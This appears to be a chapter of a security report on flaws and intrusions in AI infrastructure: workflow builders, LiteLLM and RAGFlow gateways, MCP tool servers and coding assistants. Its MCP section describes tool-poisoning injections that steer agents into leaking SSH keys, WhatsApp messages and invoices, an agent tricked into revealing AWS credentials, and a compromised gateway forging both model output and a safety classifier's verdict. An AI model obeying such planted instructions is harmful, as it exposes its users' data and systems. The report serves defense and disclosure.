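Here the developers relied on a sandbox to contain the code. A company might reasonably let many employees build workflows, believing that each can use only certain connections. If an expression can escape the sandbox, any of those employees, or anyone who steals one of their passwords, can try to use the other connections too.

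One Flowise node connects a workflow to an MCP server using settings that the user enters as text. Flowise passed this text to a JavaScript function that runs text as code, so an attacker could enter a program instead of settings. Version 3.0.6 fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2025-59528, which was rated 10.0. Unlike a custom node, the settings field didn't need to run code, and a parser that accepts only data could have read the settings safely.

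An intruder who breaks into Kestra, which schedules and runs workflows for data teams and others, may be able to reach other parts of the machine it runs on. Kestra can start a separate container for each task, but this requires access to the Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to Docker, the software that manages the containers. Docker generally carries out commands from any program that can use the socket. Such a program can inspect the other containers on the machine (including their environment variables), run commands inside them, or start a new container with access to the host's files.

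According to Microsoft's account of CVE-2026-49869, a flaw in Kestra, access to the Docker socket exposed other containers. The containers may separate tasks from each other adequately, but they give little protection from an intruder who controls the program that manages them. An operator who counts only Kestra's own stored credentials when estimating what it can reach would miss the secrets in neighboring containers. CISA added a Kestra flaw to its catalog in the same batch as one in the model gateway LiteLLM, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

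### Flaws in code libraries

LangChain and LangGraph are libraries that developers build into their own programs. A library has no login page for an attacker to find in a scan. Whether an outsider can exploit a flaw in it depends on what the developer's program passes to the vulnerable function, so two companies using the same version may face very different risks. Fixing a flaw also takes an extra step, because each developer has to update the library and release the program again.

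LangGraph saves an agent's state in checkpoints so that the agent can resume after an interruption. Programs can search these checkpoints by the labels attached to them. When LangGraph stored checkpoints in a SQLite database, it inserted the label names directly into the database query, so an attacker who controlled those names could change the query. This SQL injection vulnerability is CVE-2025-67644.

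The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, arose when LangGraph loaded a checkpoint. LangGraph stores a checkpoint as a string of bytes and loads it by turning those bytes back into Python objects, a step called deserialization. Specially prepared bytes could make LangGraph run code during this step. On its own, the flaw required an attacker who could already write to the checkpoint database, which developers could reasonably consider unlikely.

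Together, the two flaws let an attacker run code without writing anything to the database. The attacker changes the search query so that it returns a forged record. LangGraph deserializes the record as if it were one of its own checkpoints, which runs the attacker's code. The attack works only against a program that lets outsiders choose the label names in a search, but each flaw looks considerably less serious on its own.

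The LangChain flaw, CVE-2026-34070, is a path traversal that exposes files but does not run code. LangChain has functions that load a prompt template from a configuration, which can refer to other files. The functions did not check whether those files were in the intended folder. If a program accepted such configurations from its users, an attacker could enter a path to a file elsewhere on the server and read it. This worked only for certain file types, such as text, JSON and YAML, but configuration files that contain credentials often use these formats.

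### Repairs that missed another route

Langflow's fixes often blocked one route to an operation and left another open. After CVE-2026-33017, Langflow used a list of forbidden components to try to stop public workflows from executing code. The list omitted several agent components that run code, so IBM had to issue another fix, for CVE-2026-13448, in version 1.10.2. A list like this fails whenever a developer adds a component that can run code and forgets to list it.

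Langflow later offered public workflows through a second route, designed for communication between agents. That route did not call the check, according to IBM's bulletin on CVE-2026-19286. Another setting reserved custom code for administrators. The endpoint for creating components enforced this restriction, but the endpoint for building workflows accepted the same code from ordinary users, according to IBM's description of CVE-2026-19298.

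Allowing only approved code is safer than listing forbidden code. IBM took this approach after a flaw in Langflow's endpoint for custom components. IBM's *Code Injection via Custom Component Endpoint with Authentication Bypass* describes a check based on hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the code. But a hash only detects changes to the text it covers. IBM's bulletin on CVE-2026-19286 reports that an attacker could put code into a field that describes a data type. Langflow evaluated that field as Python, so the attacker could run code without changing any of the code Langflow had marked as trusted.

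These cases suggest that Langflow needed one check at the point where code runs, whichever endpoint received it. Workflows that legitimately include custom code would still need isolation, because the check would have to allow them.

### The case for defaults that suit developers

There is a reasonable case for automatic login when someone tries Langflow on a laptop that nobody else can reach, because a password adds a step before the editor without much benefit. Langflow's developers also warn, in a source code comment in version 1.12.8, that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments."

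Removing the default also causes problems for existing users. Langflow's release notes list it as a breaking change, and operators who relied on automatic login have to prepare their account before they upgrade. Some may be locked out. The Hacker News warns them not to delete or reinstall Langflow to get back in, because this can permanently remove their workflows.

A Langflow server that accepts no connections from the internet may still be exposed to attack through a developer's browser, provided the browser can reach the server. According to IBM's bulletin on CVE-2026-9103, Langflow's default settings let other websites read the server's responses. If a developer visits a malicious page, the page could use the developer's browser to request a superuser token from Langflow.

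Many copies also do not stay on laptops. Reiter and colleagues point out that Langflow encourages users to share workflows with outsiders, who can try them without installing the product or generating a key. When a prototype becomes useful, somebody moves it to a server so that colleagues can try it and leaves the default unchanged, perhaps without ever having read a warning in the source code.

Langflow 1.13 still has the automatic-login setting. A developer who wants to work without a password can turn it on with one line of configuration.

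## Model gateways and retrieval platforms

Holding keys is one of the main reasons to install a model gateway, whereas a workflow builder stores keys so that its workflows can run. A company's applications send all their model calls to the gateway, which is a single server. Without one, a company whose teams use several model providers has to give each application its own provider keys and track spending in several places.

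Suppose the company with the invoice agent installs LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. An administrator enters the company's provider keys and issues the finance team a virtual key, which works only at the gateway. The agent runtime sends this virtual key with each call. The gateway looks up the key in a database to find which team it belongs to, which models that team may use and how much of its budget is left. If the call is within those limits, the gateway substitutes the real provider key and forwards the request. When the answer arrives, the gateway records the cost and passes the answer to the runtime.

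The finance team never handles the provider key, but the gateway needs every team's provider keys in usable form. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes what an intruder on the server could take. The master key gives administrator access to the gateway. Provider keys in configuration files or environment variables are in plain text, and those in the database are encrypted with a "salt key" stored on the same host. If the gateway also connects agents to tools, it holds the credentials for those too. All prompts and answers pass through it, including any source code, customer data or passwords they contain. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that about a third of the cloud environments in data from the security firm Wiz contain LiteLLM.

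### A connection test that runs commands

LiteLLM can connect agents to tool servers through MCP. Some tool servers run on the gateway's own machine, and the gateway starts them with a command from their configuration. A test function lets users try a configuration before saving it. In versions 1.74.2 through 1.83.6, anyone with a valid gateway key could use this function to run any command on that machine. This flaw is CVE-2026-42271, and version 1.83.7 restricted the test to administrators.

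The need for a key seemed to limit the danger until May 26, 2026, when CVE-2026-48710 became public. This flaw is in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses. Every web request has a Host header, which names the site the caller wants. *When the AI Gateway Becomes the Blast Radius*, by the head of the access-control company Permit.io, explains that a malformed Host header could make the access code check a different path from the one the server then used, so an attacker could get past the login check on a protected function.

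On June 1, researchers at Horizon3.ai confirmed that the two flaws together let an attacker run commands on the gateway without any key. Their notice, *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*, rates the combination 10.0. LiteLLM, however, says the login bypass required three specific conditions, and notes that the attacker had to be able to reach the gateway with an arbitrary Host header. It fixed the bypass in version 1.84.0, so an operator who had stopped at 1.83.7 and had not updated Starlette may still have been exposed to it. Wiz reports that CISA listed CVE-2026-42271 as exploited in June and that other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks using both flaws.

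Administrators can still register tool servers that run commands on the gateway, which Obsidian Security calls a trade-off, not a bug. Anyone who steals the master key can therefore take over the gateway without exploiting any flaw. On November 26, VulnCheck added CVE-2026-136535, another command injection flaw in the code that handles these commands, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities (Torres, 2026, *3 flaws exploited*).

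### Failed checks and default keys

LiteLLM's MCP endpoint accepts LiteLLM keys and OAuth tokens for outside services such as GitHub, which it forwards to those services to check. The code first tried each token as a LiteLLM key. If that failed, it treated the token as one for an outside service and opened a session anyway. Shriki found that a one-character token was enough to open a session. This flaw, CVE-2026-59822, affects versions before 1.84.0, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*.

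The intruder could then use any tool that the operator had opened to all the gateway's users, perhaps to query a database or read a code repository. That would make the gateway a confused deputy. LiteLLM's documentation recommends opening only low-risk tools to everyone, such as internal knowledge bases and calendars. But tools that are low-risk for employees to use may still reveal a lot to a stranger. By September 9, 2026, CISA had listed the flaw as exploited.

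Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key. Of those, 191 required no authentication, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. LiteLLM's quick-start guides use this key throughout, so if an operator copies the example and never changes the key, anyone who has read the guide can get administrator access without finding a flaw.

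Attackers routinely try this key. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 2,704 requests to a decoy gateway. The requests targeted a different test function, which checks the connection to a model provider. The attackers used the default master key and gave their own server's address as the provider's, hoping the gateway would send the real provider key to their server.

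LiteLLM also lets an administrator set up a route that forwards requests to any address. On a cloud server, that includes the internal address that issues temporary credentials for the server's cloud role, and Shriki warns that an intruder with administrator access could collect them this way. The technique still works, because it isn't considered a vulnerability and nobody has fixed it.

### SQL injection in the key check

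A gateway looks up a virtual key before it knows who is calling, so the lookup must handle untrusted input safely. In LiteLLM 1.81.16 through 1.83.6, one form of this query inserted the caller's key directly into the query text, so an attacker could send database commands in place of a key. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) explains that an attacker could reach this query through the gateway's error handling without logging in, then read the database and possibly change it. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026) lists the severity as 9.8.

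The database alone might not give the attacker working provider keys, because LiteLLM encrypts them and the salt key is stored elsewhere. But runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could combine this flaw with others disclosed at the same time to run code on the server. In LiteLLM's official container images, that code would run as root.

Dholakia and Jaffer write in *Security Update* that LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its bug bounty program and released a fix before publishing the advisory. The advisory came out on April 24, 2026. Penligent cites Sysdig's finding that the first attempts to exploit the flaw came 36 hours and 7 minutes after GitHub's advisory database indexed it. An operator who learned of the flaw from the advisory therefore had about a day and a half to upgrade before the attempts began. The attackers targeted the database tables most likely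 to be valuable, so they evidently knew how LiteLLM stores its data.

LiteLLM has since opened a private registry where it distributes fixes for the most severe flaws before releasing them publicly. The company reasons that attackers can use AI agents to work out an exploit from a public patch. Early access should help operators who install from the registry, but those who rely on public releases still can't upgrade until attackers can see the fix too.

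### From ordinary user to administrator

Virtual keys are supposed to let a company give many people access to models without giving them control of the gateway. Obsidian Security found that an ordinary LiteLLM user could create a key that gave access to administrator functions (CVE-2026-47101). A virtual key can include a list of the gateway functions it may use, which is meant to limit the key. But the gateway also treated the list as a grant of permission, and it let users write the list themselves.

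One of those functions, which updated user records, checked that users were editing their own record but not which fields they changed, so a user could change their role to administrator (CVE-2026-47102). The user could then write a custom guardrail, a piece of code that inspects traffic through the gateway, and escape the restrictions on that code to run commands on the server (CVE-2026-40217). Obsidian Security rates the whole chain 9.9. It reported the flaws on February 19, 2026, and LiteLLM completed the fixes on April 25 with version 1.83.14.

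Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports that decoy gateways received 569 requests matching the guardrail flaw between April 15 and May 24. Each included a guess at the master key. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) reports that CISA did not add the flaw to its catalog until November 18.

Researchers are still finding serious flaws in LiteLLM. On December 6, 2026, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (2026) listed CVE-2026-145672, which has a severity of 10 and lets an attacker read files without logging in. But LiteLLM also gets unusual scrutiny. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) reports that the organizers of the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 chose it as a target, and the security firm Trail of Bits has reviewed its code. A less popular gateway may have fewer published flaws only because fewer people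 have looked for them.

### Microsoft's LiteLLM case

In August 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion into a company's LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft assesses "with high confidence" that the attackers likely got in by exploiting the gateway's exposed interface. It considers the activity consistent with chaining CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710, but does not say it confirmed which flaw they used.

The attackers first read the gateway's environment variables and picked out the values that looked like secrets, including provider keys, the master key, passwords for the administration page and the database connection string. Their program had three ways of sending out the results, in case the server lacked one of the tools or blocked a connection.

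The attackers then downloaded a second program and disguised it as an ordinary Linux service. The program checked its permissions, which ports were open and whether other intruders' cryptocurrency miners were already running. The attackers prepared the processor for mining and deleted the scheduled tasks that would have restarted rival miners.

The attackers used the database connection string to access a PostgreSQL database on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They copied the tables that hold model settings and virtual keys, and sent the contents out in small pieces. Microsoft says these records could include provider keys, though the attackers would have needed the salt key to read any that LiteLLM had encrypted.

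To keep their access, the attackers added their own SSH key to a service account, hid programs that would restart themselves, and marked files as unchangeable to make them harder to delete. Upgrading LiteLLM would have fixed the vulnerability they had used to get in, but they could still have logged in with the SSH key. They could also have used the stolen provider keys from any computer until somebody revoked those keys.

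The theft of the keys was probably more serious than the mining, which uses only the server's processing power and creates a load that an administrator may notice. Microsoft does not report whether anyone used the keys.

### The RAGFlow case

RAGFlow is a retrieval platform, a system that stores an organization's documents. It finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It needs access to the documents and a key for each model provider it uses. RAGFlow keeps separate model settings for each tenant, a customer or group that shares the installation with others.

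In the intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the attackers first got the RAGFlow server to fetch an address they supplied, possibly to test whether they could make it send requests for them. Several days later they ran code on the server. Microsoft again has high confidence that they likely got in through the exposed application, but low confidence about which vulnerability, if any, let them run the code. It lists several published RAGFlow flaws as possibilities.

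The attackers' code found the part of RAGFlow that saves model settings and planted a hidden file among the application's own files. The attackers also changed a startup file so that RAGFlow would load the hidden code whenever it started. When someone added a provider key, the hidden code copied the key, the model's name and the provider's address, and sent them to the attackers. If the copying failed, the code suppressed the error so that RAGFlow kept running normally. Microsoft saw no miner in this case.

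This makes recovery harder. An administrator who suspects a theft will normally replace the provider keys, but if the planted code is still running, the attackers will get the new keys too. The administrator has to remove the code before entering new keys, most safely by rebuilding the installation from a clean copy. Restarting RAGFlow isn't enough if the altered files remain.

### Altering the model's answers

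A gateway intruder can also alter the answers that appear to come from the model. With administrator access, they can point a model's name at their own server, which then receives the prompts and can return any answer. An intruder who can run code on the gateway can edit answers as they pass through, without changing the routing. LiteLLM supports extensions called callbacks that can read and rewrite every request and answer. Obsidian Security warns that callbacks loaded from the configuration file do not appear on the administration page.

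An intruder who alters a model's output at the gateway could make a chatbot give false or misleading answers. The consequences are more serious for an agent, because the runtime acts on the tool requests in that output. If the intruder adds a request to run a command, the runtime cannot reliably distinguish it from one the model wrote. Encrypting the connection to the gateway does not prevent this, because the gateway has to decrypt the traffic to do its work. Unlike prompt injection, the attack does not depend on the model following the intruder's instructions.

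Obsidian Security showed that a compromised LiteLLM gateway could make Claude Code run a command on a developer's computer. Claude Code was in a mode where an automatic classifier approves tool calls instead of the developer. When the user typed a one-word greeting, the gateway replaced the model's answer with a request to run the command. The classifier's safety check went through the same gateway, so the researchers altered that too, making the command look permitted. Claude Code ran the command, and the gateway removed the evidence from the next request to the model. Microsoft reported no such tampering in its LiteLLM case.

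An intruder who controls a gateway can therefore use the permissions of every agent that relies on it, even though the gateway holds none of those agents' credentials. If the invoice agent uses a compromised gateway, the intruder can request changes to the accounting database without having its password. A safety check can stop this only if the intruder cannot also alter the check. For example, a developer who approves each command on their own screen would at least see the forged one.

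An error at LiteLLM that lasted from July 4 to July 10, 2026, suggests how long altered traffic can go unnoticed. According to LiteLLM's incident report, an update moved some instructions to a different place in requests from Claude Code to models on Amazon's Bedrock service. This broke prompt caching, which makes repeated input cheaper. Among customers who reported the problem, teams' daily spending rose to two or three times its usual level. The answers remained correct, so the problem was visible only in the bill and the caching statistics.

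### When to centralize keys

Despite these risks, a gateway can be safer than letting every team manage its own provider keys. After its investigation, Microsoft advised securing gateways rather than abandoning them. It recommends giving each team a separate virtual key with a spending limit, so that someone who steals a key can spend only that team's budget. An administrator can also replace a provider key in one place, without finding every application that uses it. If each caller has its own identity, the gateway's logs can show which team or employee made a request, a benefit that LiteLLM promotes for agents shared between business units.

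These benefits depend on how people use the gateway. If several teams share one key with administrator rights, the logs can't show who did what, and nobody can revoke one team's access without interrupting the others. Logs can also expose secrets. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that certain custom guardrails could make it log API keys in plain text, where administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

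A calculation with invented numbers shows when centralizing helps. Suppose each of 20 teams has an independent 5% chance per year of leaking the provider key it holds, and a gateway has a 2% chance of being taken over.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one provider key in a year | Average number of keys lost per year | Most keys lost in one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teams, each with its own key | 64% | 1 | 1 |
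| 20 teams sharing one key | 64% | 0.64 | 1, but all the teams depend on it |
| A gateway holding 20 keys | 2% | 0.4 | 20 |

The gateway lowers the average loss as long as its chance of takeover is below 5%, the chance that a given team leaks its key. But if the gateway is taken over, the company loses all 20 keys at once. It may also lose its prompts, its tool credentials and control of its agents, which are not included in the table. Leaked virtual keys would add smaller losses.

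Centralizing is most likely to lower risk when teams would otherwise copy one powerful key into many applications, and when the gateway has a competent owner who patches it quickly and keeps its administration page off the internet. It is likely to raise risk when the gateway is public, still has its default key, or serves organizations that have no other reason to share a system. Adding tool access to the same server also increases the harm a breach could do. A company can limit the damage by running separate gateways for groups with different needs, though it then has more servers to patch.

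Spending limits set with the provider help too, because they still apply after an intruder steals the real key from the gateway. Microsoft also recommends blocking outgoing connections except those to the providers and services the gateway needs. This is more practical for a gateway than for a web-browsing agent, because a gateway usually needs to reach only a few destinations.

After attackers take over a gateway, the company running it has to replace every credential the gateway held, because attackers can use any that still work. In May 2026, LiteLLM staff accidentally published the master key to one of their agent systems. They identified it as needing revocation, but nobody revoked it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the malicious version of LiteLLM that attackers published that October to this key.

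## Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

LiteLLM's connection-test flaw was in a feature for setting up tool servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents and these servers a common format, so developers don't have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and, as Tom's Hardware reports, later donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. The main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the maintainers' announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

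### How a tool call works

Suppose the invoice agent's developer adds a tool server that supplies exchange rates. The part of the agent runtime that communicates with tool servers is called the client. Under the current version of the protocol, dated July 28, 2026, a call takes five steps.

1. The client connects, either by starting the server as a program on its own machine or by contacting a network address. Earlier versions required an opening handshake. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities instead.

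2. The client requests a list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts.

3. The runtime puts these definitions into the model's input along with the employee's request. The model selects the exchange-rate tool and fills in the two currencies.

4. The client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server. The runtime can first show them to a person for approval. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends this but does not require it.

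5. The server does the work and returns a result, which the runtime adds to the model's input. If the server needs more information first, such as a confirmation before deleting files, it returns a request for that, and the client repeats the call with the answer.

A tool server's operator supplies text to the model in the tool's description before a call and in the result after it. The server's list of tools can also change.

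### Local processes and network services

A tool server can have very different permissions depending on where it runs.

| | Local process | Network service |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The agent runtime, using a command from its configuration | The operator, on a separate machine |
| Who can call it | Normally only the runtime that started it | Anyone who can reach the address, unless it requires a login |
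| Permissions on the machine | Those of the user running the agent | Those the operator gave the server |
| Credentials for other services | Usually environment variables or configuration files | The user's OAuth authorization, or a credential stored by the operator |
| When its descriptions can change | When somebody updates the package | Whenever the operator chooses |

A local exchange-rate server does not need the user's SSH keys, but it can read them unless it is isolated. A network server cannot read the user's disk and gets only what the agent sends it, but the user has to trust its operator with that data and with any later changes to the tool. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends local servers for private data.

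The Agentic AI Foundation describes MCP's original setting as a single application talking to a server on the same machine, where a login would have added little. The first version had no login mechanism, and developers then put servers on the internet.

### Servers without a login

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They sent each address an MCP handshake and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered tools without a login, 29% required a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth.

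The researchers took a closer look at a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one held customer records and was meant for a company's internal use. Anyone who connected to it could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 open MCP services on April 28, 2026. By May 6 Censys had found more than 21,000, but it had started scanning for MCP only on April 24, so much of the increase probably came from finding servers that were already online. An earlier search by the security firm Knostic had found 1,862.

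Censys read the lists of tools but never ran any. It classed 687 services as offering control of the underlying system, and about 90 had tools with names such as "run_command". Censys acknowledges that some of these may be decoys or unfinished projects. One server with "prod-corp" in its name listed what looked like a company's API keys, and Censys concluded it was most likely a decoy.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested the tools on MCP servers. Over four runs in July 2026, Padilla drew candidates from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet scans, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. The tests found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including SQL injection. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, though a server without OAuth can still require a fixed key. By the same measure, about 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample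 lacked OAuth. Open servers are easier to test, which may have raised Padilla's figure.

Padilla reports 687 tools that can run shell commands. Censys found exactly the same number of system-control services in a much larger sample, so Padilla's count may not be independent. All such counts also call for caution because 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in the third run had disappeared about three days later. Padilla attributes this to developers deploying servers quickly without a security review, but some servers may have been short-lived demonstrations or temporarily offline.

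Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* comes closest to measuring harm, though it gives neither the number of servers nor the dates. About 70% of the exposed servers listed all their tools to anonymous callers, 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and 10% gave access to a sensitive system. A server can list its tools to anyone and still reject unauthorized calls, so studies that only check the lists overstate how many servers anonymous callers can use.

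None of these studies measured how servers store the credentials they use for other systems, and a scan from outside generally cannot reveal this. Zhou and colleagues' 29% figure refers to the keys that callers present. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, which shows that many developers keep credentials there, but the count does not give the share of servers whose credentials are stored this way.

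### One credential for every caller

A tool server often connects to a database or business application with a single stored credential. If the server has no login, anyone who can reach it gets the access that credential allows. Wiz found one server that returned a named person's retirement-account balance. Another let anonymous callers list every database connected to a company's reporting system and run any query on them.

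Adding a login solves only part of the problem. If an intern and the finance manager both log in to a tool server that uses a single password to read the accounting database, the intern can read whatever the manager can unless the server checks what each of them may see. Without that check, the server is a confused deputy. *Why MCP security is different* attributes this to the protocol, because a request does not inherently identify the user behind it. With MCP's optional authorization, the token can identify the user, but the server's developer still has to use that information to limit the request.

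Such misuse is hard to detect. The database receives a valid request with the server's usual credential, so no failed login triggers an alert.

Some tools pass the caller's text to a second agent that has shell access on the server. Wiz tested one such agent whose only access control was the model's judgment. The agent refused a direct request for its AWS credentials but returned them when Wiz asked it to validate its cloud role by retrieving the role's metadata.

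A broad credential can be dangerous even on a server with one user. Censys recounts a May 2025 demonstration in which Invariant Labs planted instructions in a GitHub issue, a public report about a software project. An agent read the issue through GitHub's tool server and disclosed information about the user's private repositories. The agent needed access to only one public project, but its credential also covered the private repositories.

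### Descriptions that steer the model

In a tool poisoning attack, the operator of a tool server puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. Censys found a server, apparently built as a demonstration, with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's MCP configuration and private SSH key first and include them in the call as a "sidenote". The server had no access to those files, so the attack depended on the agent opening them with another tool and sending the contents.

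A hostile server can exploit the permissions of every other tool the agent has. The NSA describes an experiment with an agent connected to a legitimate WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions got the agent to disclose WhatsApp messages. Its operator had made it look harmless at installation, and it switched to hostile instructions after its second use.

The current specification forbids a server from changing its set of tools as a side effect of other requests, but the set can still change over time, and an attacker would ignore the rule. Under the specification, clients also shouldn't trust a tool's annotations, such as a read-only label, unless they trust the server. Clients can't treat descriptions the same way, because the model can't choose a tool without them.

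### Microsoft's invoice case

In June 2026, Microsoft published an account of a finance agent whose bank-details tool changed after approval. The agent was connected to the company's list of approved suppliers, its Outlook mail, and the outside service that checked bank details.

The update changed only the description written for the model, leaving the tool's name and the summary shown to users as they were. The new description presented the summary of thirty unpaid invoices as a requirement for detecting fraud. In the configurations Microsoft describes, a changed description does not trigger a new approval, so nobody reviewed the instruction before it took effect.

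The agent sent the summary in an extra argument of the bank-details call. The analyst had asked about only one supplier. The team had approved a service that checks bank details, but nobody had approved sending it the invoices. Even so, each step used access that somebody had granted.

A login requirement would not have prevented this, because the agent was an authorized caller. Microsoft advises enabling only the tools an agent needs, which limits other attacks, but the team needed this tool. Microsoft also advises reviewing changes to tool descriptions as carefully as changes to an agent's standing instructions, which is more relevant here. A client could enforce this by keeping a copy of the approved definition and blocking the tool whenever the definition changes. Showing the analyst the arguments before the call, as the specification recommends, would also have given her a chance to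 notice the invoices.

Checking a tool's description does not protect the model from instructions in the tool's results. A server operator who wants to steer the model can put the same instructions in a result, and results are harder to check in advance because they normally differ from call to call.

### Tokens issued for another service

Suppose a company's calendar and accounting tool servers use the same login service. An employee authorizes an agent to use the calendar, and the calendar server receives her token with each request. If the accounting server checks only that the token is genuine and has not expired, whoever runs or breaks into the calendar server can use her token to read the accounts.

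To prevent this, a token can name its audience, the service it is for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject tokens issued for any other service. A server also must not forward the token it received. To get data from GitHub, for example, it has to use a separate token that GitHub issued to it.

A server that connects users to GitHub can still become a confused deputy while obtaining that token. It may use one identity at GitHub for all the agents it serves, so GitHub can't distinguish an attacker's program from the user's own agent. If GitHub accepts the user's earlier consent, the attacker's program may get access without the user's approval. The specification therefore requires such a server to obtain the user's consent for each newly registered client. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 similarly connected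 users to another service.

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and the researchers confirmed 325 in total. The most common kind affected 96.6% of the servers and involved dynamic registration, which lets a new client register itself automatically. Some login services let anyone register a client with any return address, so an attacker could register their own and send a user a link to a genuine login page. If the user approved the request, the login service would send the attacker a code to exchange for the user's token.

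The researchers selected only servers that offered dynamic registration and excluded 316 because of strict company access controls, so the sample was not representative of all OAuth servers.

### What the specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Network servers that support it should follow the OAuth rules, and local servers should take credentials from their environment. If a client sends a request without a token, a server that requires authorization points the client to a login service. The user logs in and consents in a browser. The client then obtains a token for that server and includes it in every request.

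The client must name the intended server when it requests a token. It must also use PKCE, a one-time secret that prevents someone who intercepts the login code from exchanging it for a token. The July 2026 revision added a check against mix-up attacks, in which a malicious login service tricks a client into sending it a code that another service issued. The maintainers consider these attacks more of a risk in MCP because one client often deals with many servers (release-candidate post, Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client must now compare the name of the issuing service with the one it expected. But login services are only encouraged to include the name, and the client may proceed if a service neither includes it nor promises to.

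The revision also began replacing dynamic registration with a document that each client publishes at a web address. Login services may still accept dynamic registration for now, so the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found will not disappear immediately.

Several decisions remain with whoever builds the client or server:

- whether to require a login at all
- which users may call which tools
- whether a person approves a call, and whether a changed tool needs new approval
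- how long tokens last, although the specification recommends short lifetimes
- what to log

The *Tools* page says servers must "implement proper access controls", but it does not define them, and authorization remains optional. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* adds that the July changes do not cover the agent's own identity or how one agent passes authority to another. Tigera sells security products, but its criticism is consistent with the text of the specification.

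New rules also take time to reach existing servers. Censys found 0.7% of services using the November 2025 version of the protocol and 89.4% using the March 2025 version. Wiz found that nearly all the servers it scanned used the original 2024 version, which had no login mechanism. In the older handshake, the client proposes a version and the server may accept it, so the versions the two scanners proposed may explain part of the difference.

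### Configuration that starts programs

When an agent runtime starts a local tool server from its configuration, it can't check whether the program is a tool server until the program is running. Anyone who can write the configuration can therefore run any program with the runtime's permissions.

This matters much less when users write the configuration on their own laptops. It becomes remote code execution when a server accepts the configuration from other people over a network, as LiteLLM's connection test did. MCP Inspector, a program for testing tool servers, had a related flaw, CVE-2025-49596. The NSA reports that the flaw let attackers run code by sending crafted messages, and that version 0.14.1 fixed it.

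The security firm OX Security blames the protocol itself, because its official development kits pass the command to the operating system without checking it. Every product built on them has the same risk. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic declined to change this behavior and called it "expected".

Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports a similar defense from another security firm, ARMO, which compares starting a local server to installing a software package. Patch Day Alert sides with OX Security, citing more than 14 CVEs and the same kind of flaw in Langflow, Flowise, LiteLLM and the coding assistants Cursor and Windsurf.

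ARMO's comparison with installing a package is fair for a user who chooses and installs a server. Filtering the command would also be difficult, because many tool servers need Python, and a filter that allows Python allows almost any Python program. But people who install packages don't expect a web form to let strangers do the same on their server. So many products made this mistake that the development kits should probably have made it harder to make, for example by accepting only commands an administrator had approved in advance.

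More broadly, the maintainers answer that a protocol can't control what applications do with it. TechInformed reports that the specification acknowledges MCP can open "arbitrary data access and code execution paths" and leaves the software that uses it to enforce consent and tool safety. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), on the foundation's blog, describes the July revision as turning lessons from confused-deputy failures into binding requirements. Those requirements cover logins and tokens. The revision's list of changes includes no restriction on the commands that start local servers, so each product still has to control who can set those commands.

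## Coding assistants and personal agents with shell access

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex usually run on a programmer's computer, under the programmer's account. They can read and edit files and run shell commands. Desktop operating systems mostly grant access by account rather than by program, so unless something isolates the assistant, a command it runs can do whatever the programmer could do by typing it.

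### What a developer's account can reach

On a typical work laptop, the user's account can open the source code of every project on the disk. Command-line tools for cloud services often keep their logins in the home folder, so a program can use them without asking for a password. SSH keys give access to other machines. A developer who maintains a public package may have a saved token for publishing new versions, which an intruder could use to send code to everyone who installs the package. The laptop may also be on the company's internal network, where some services accept any caller because outsiders aren't supposed to reach them.

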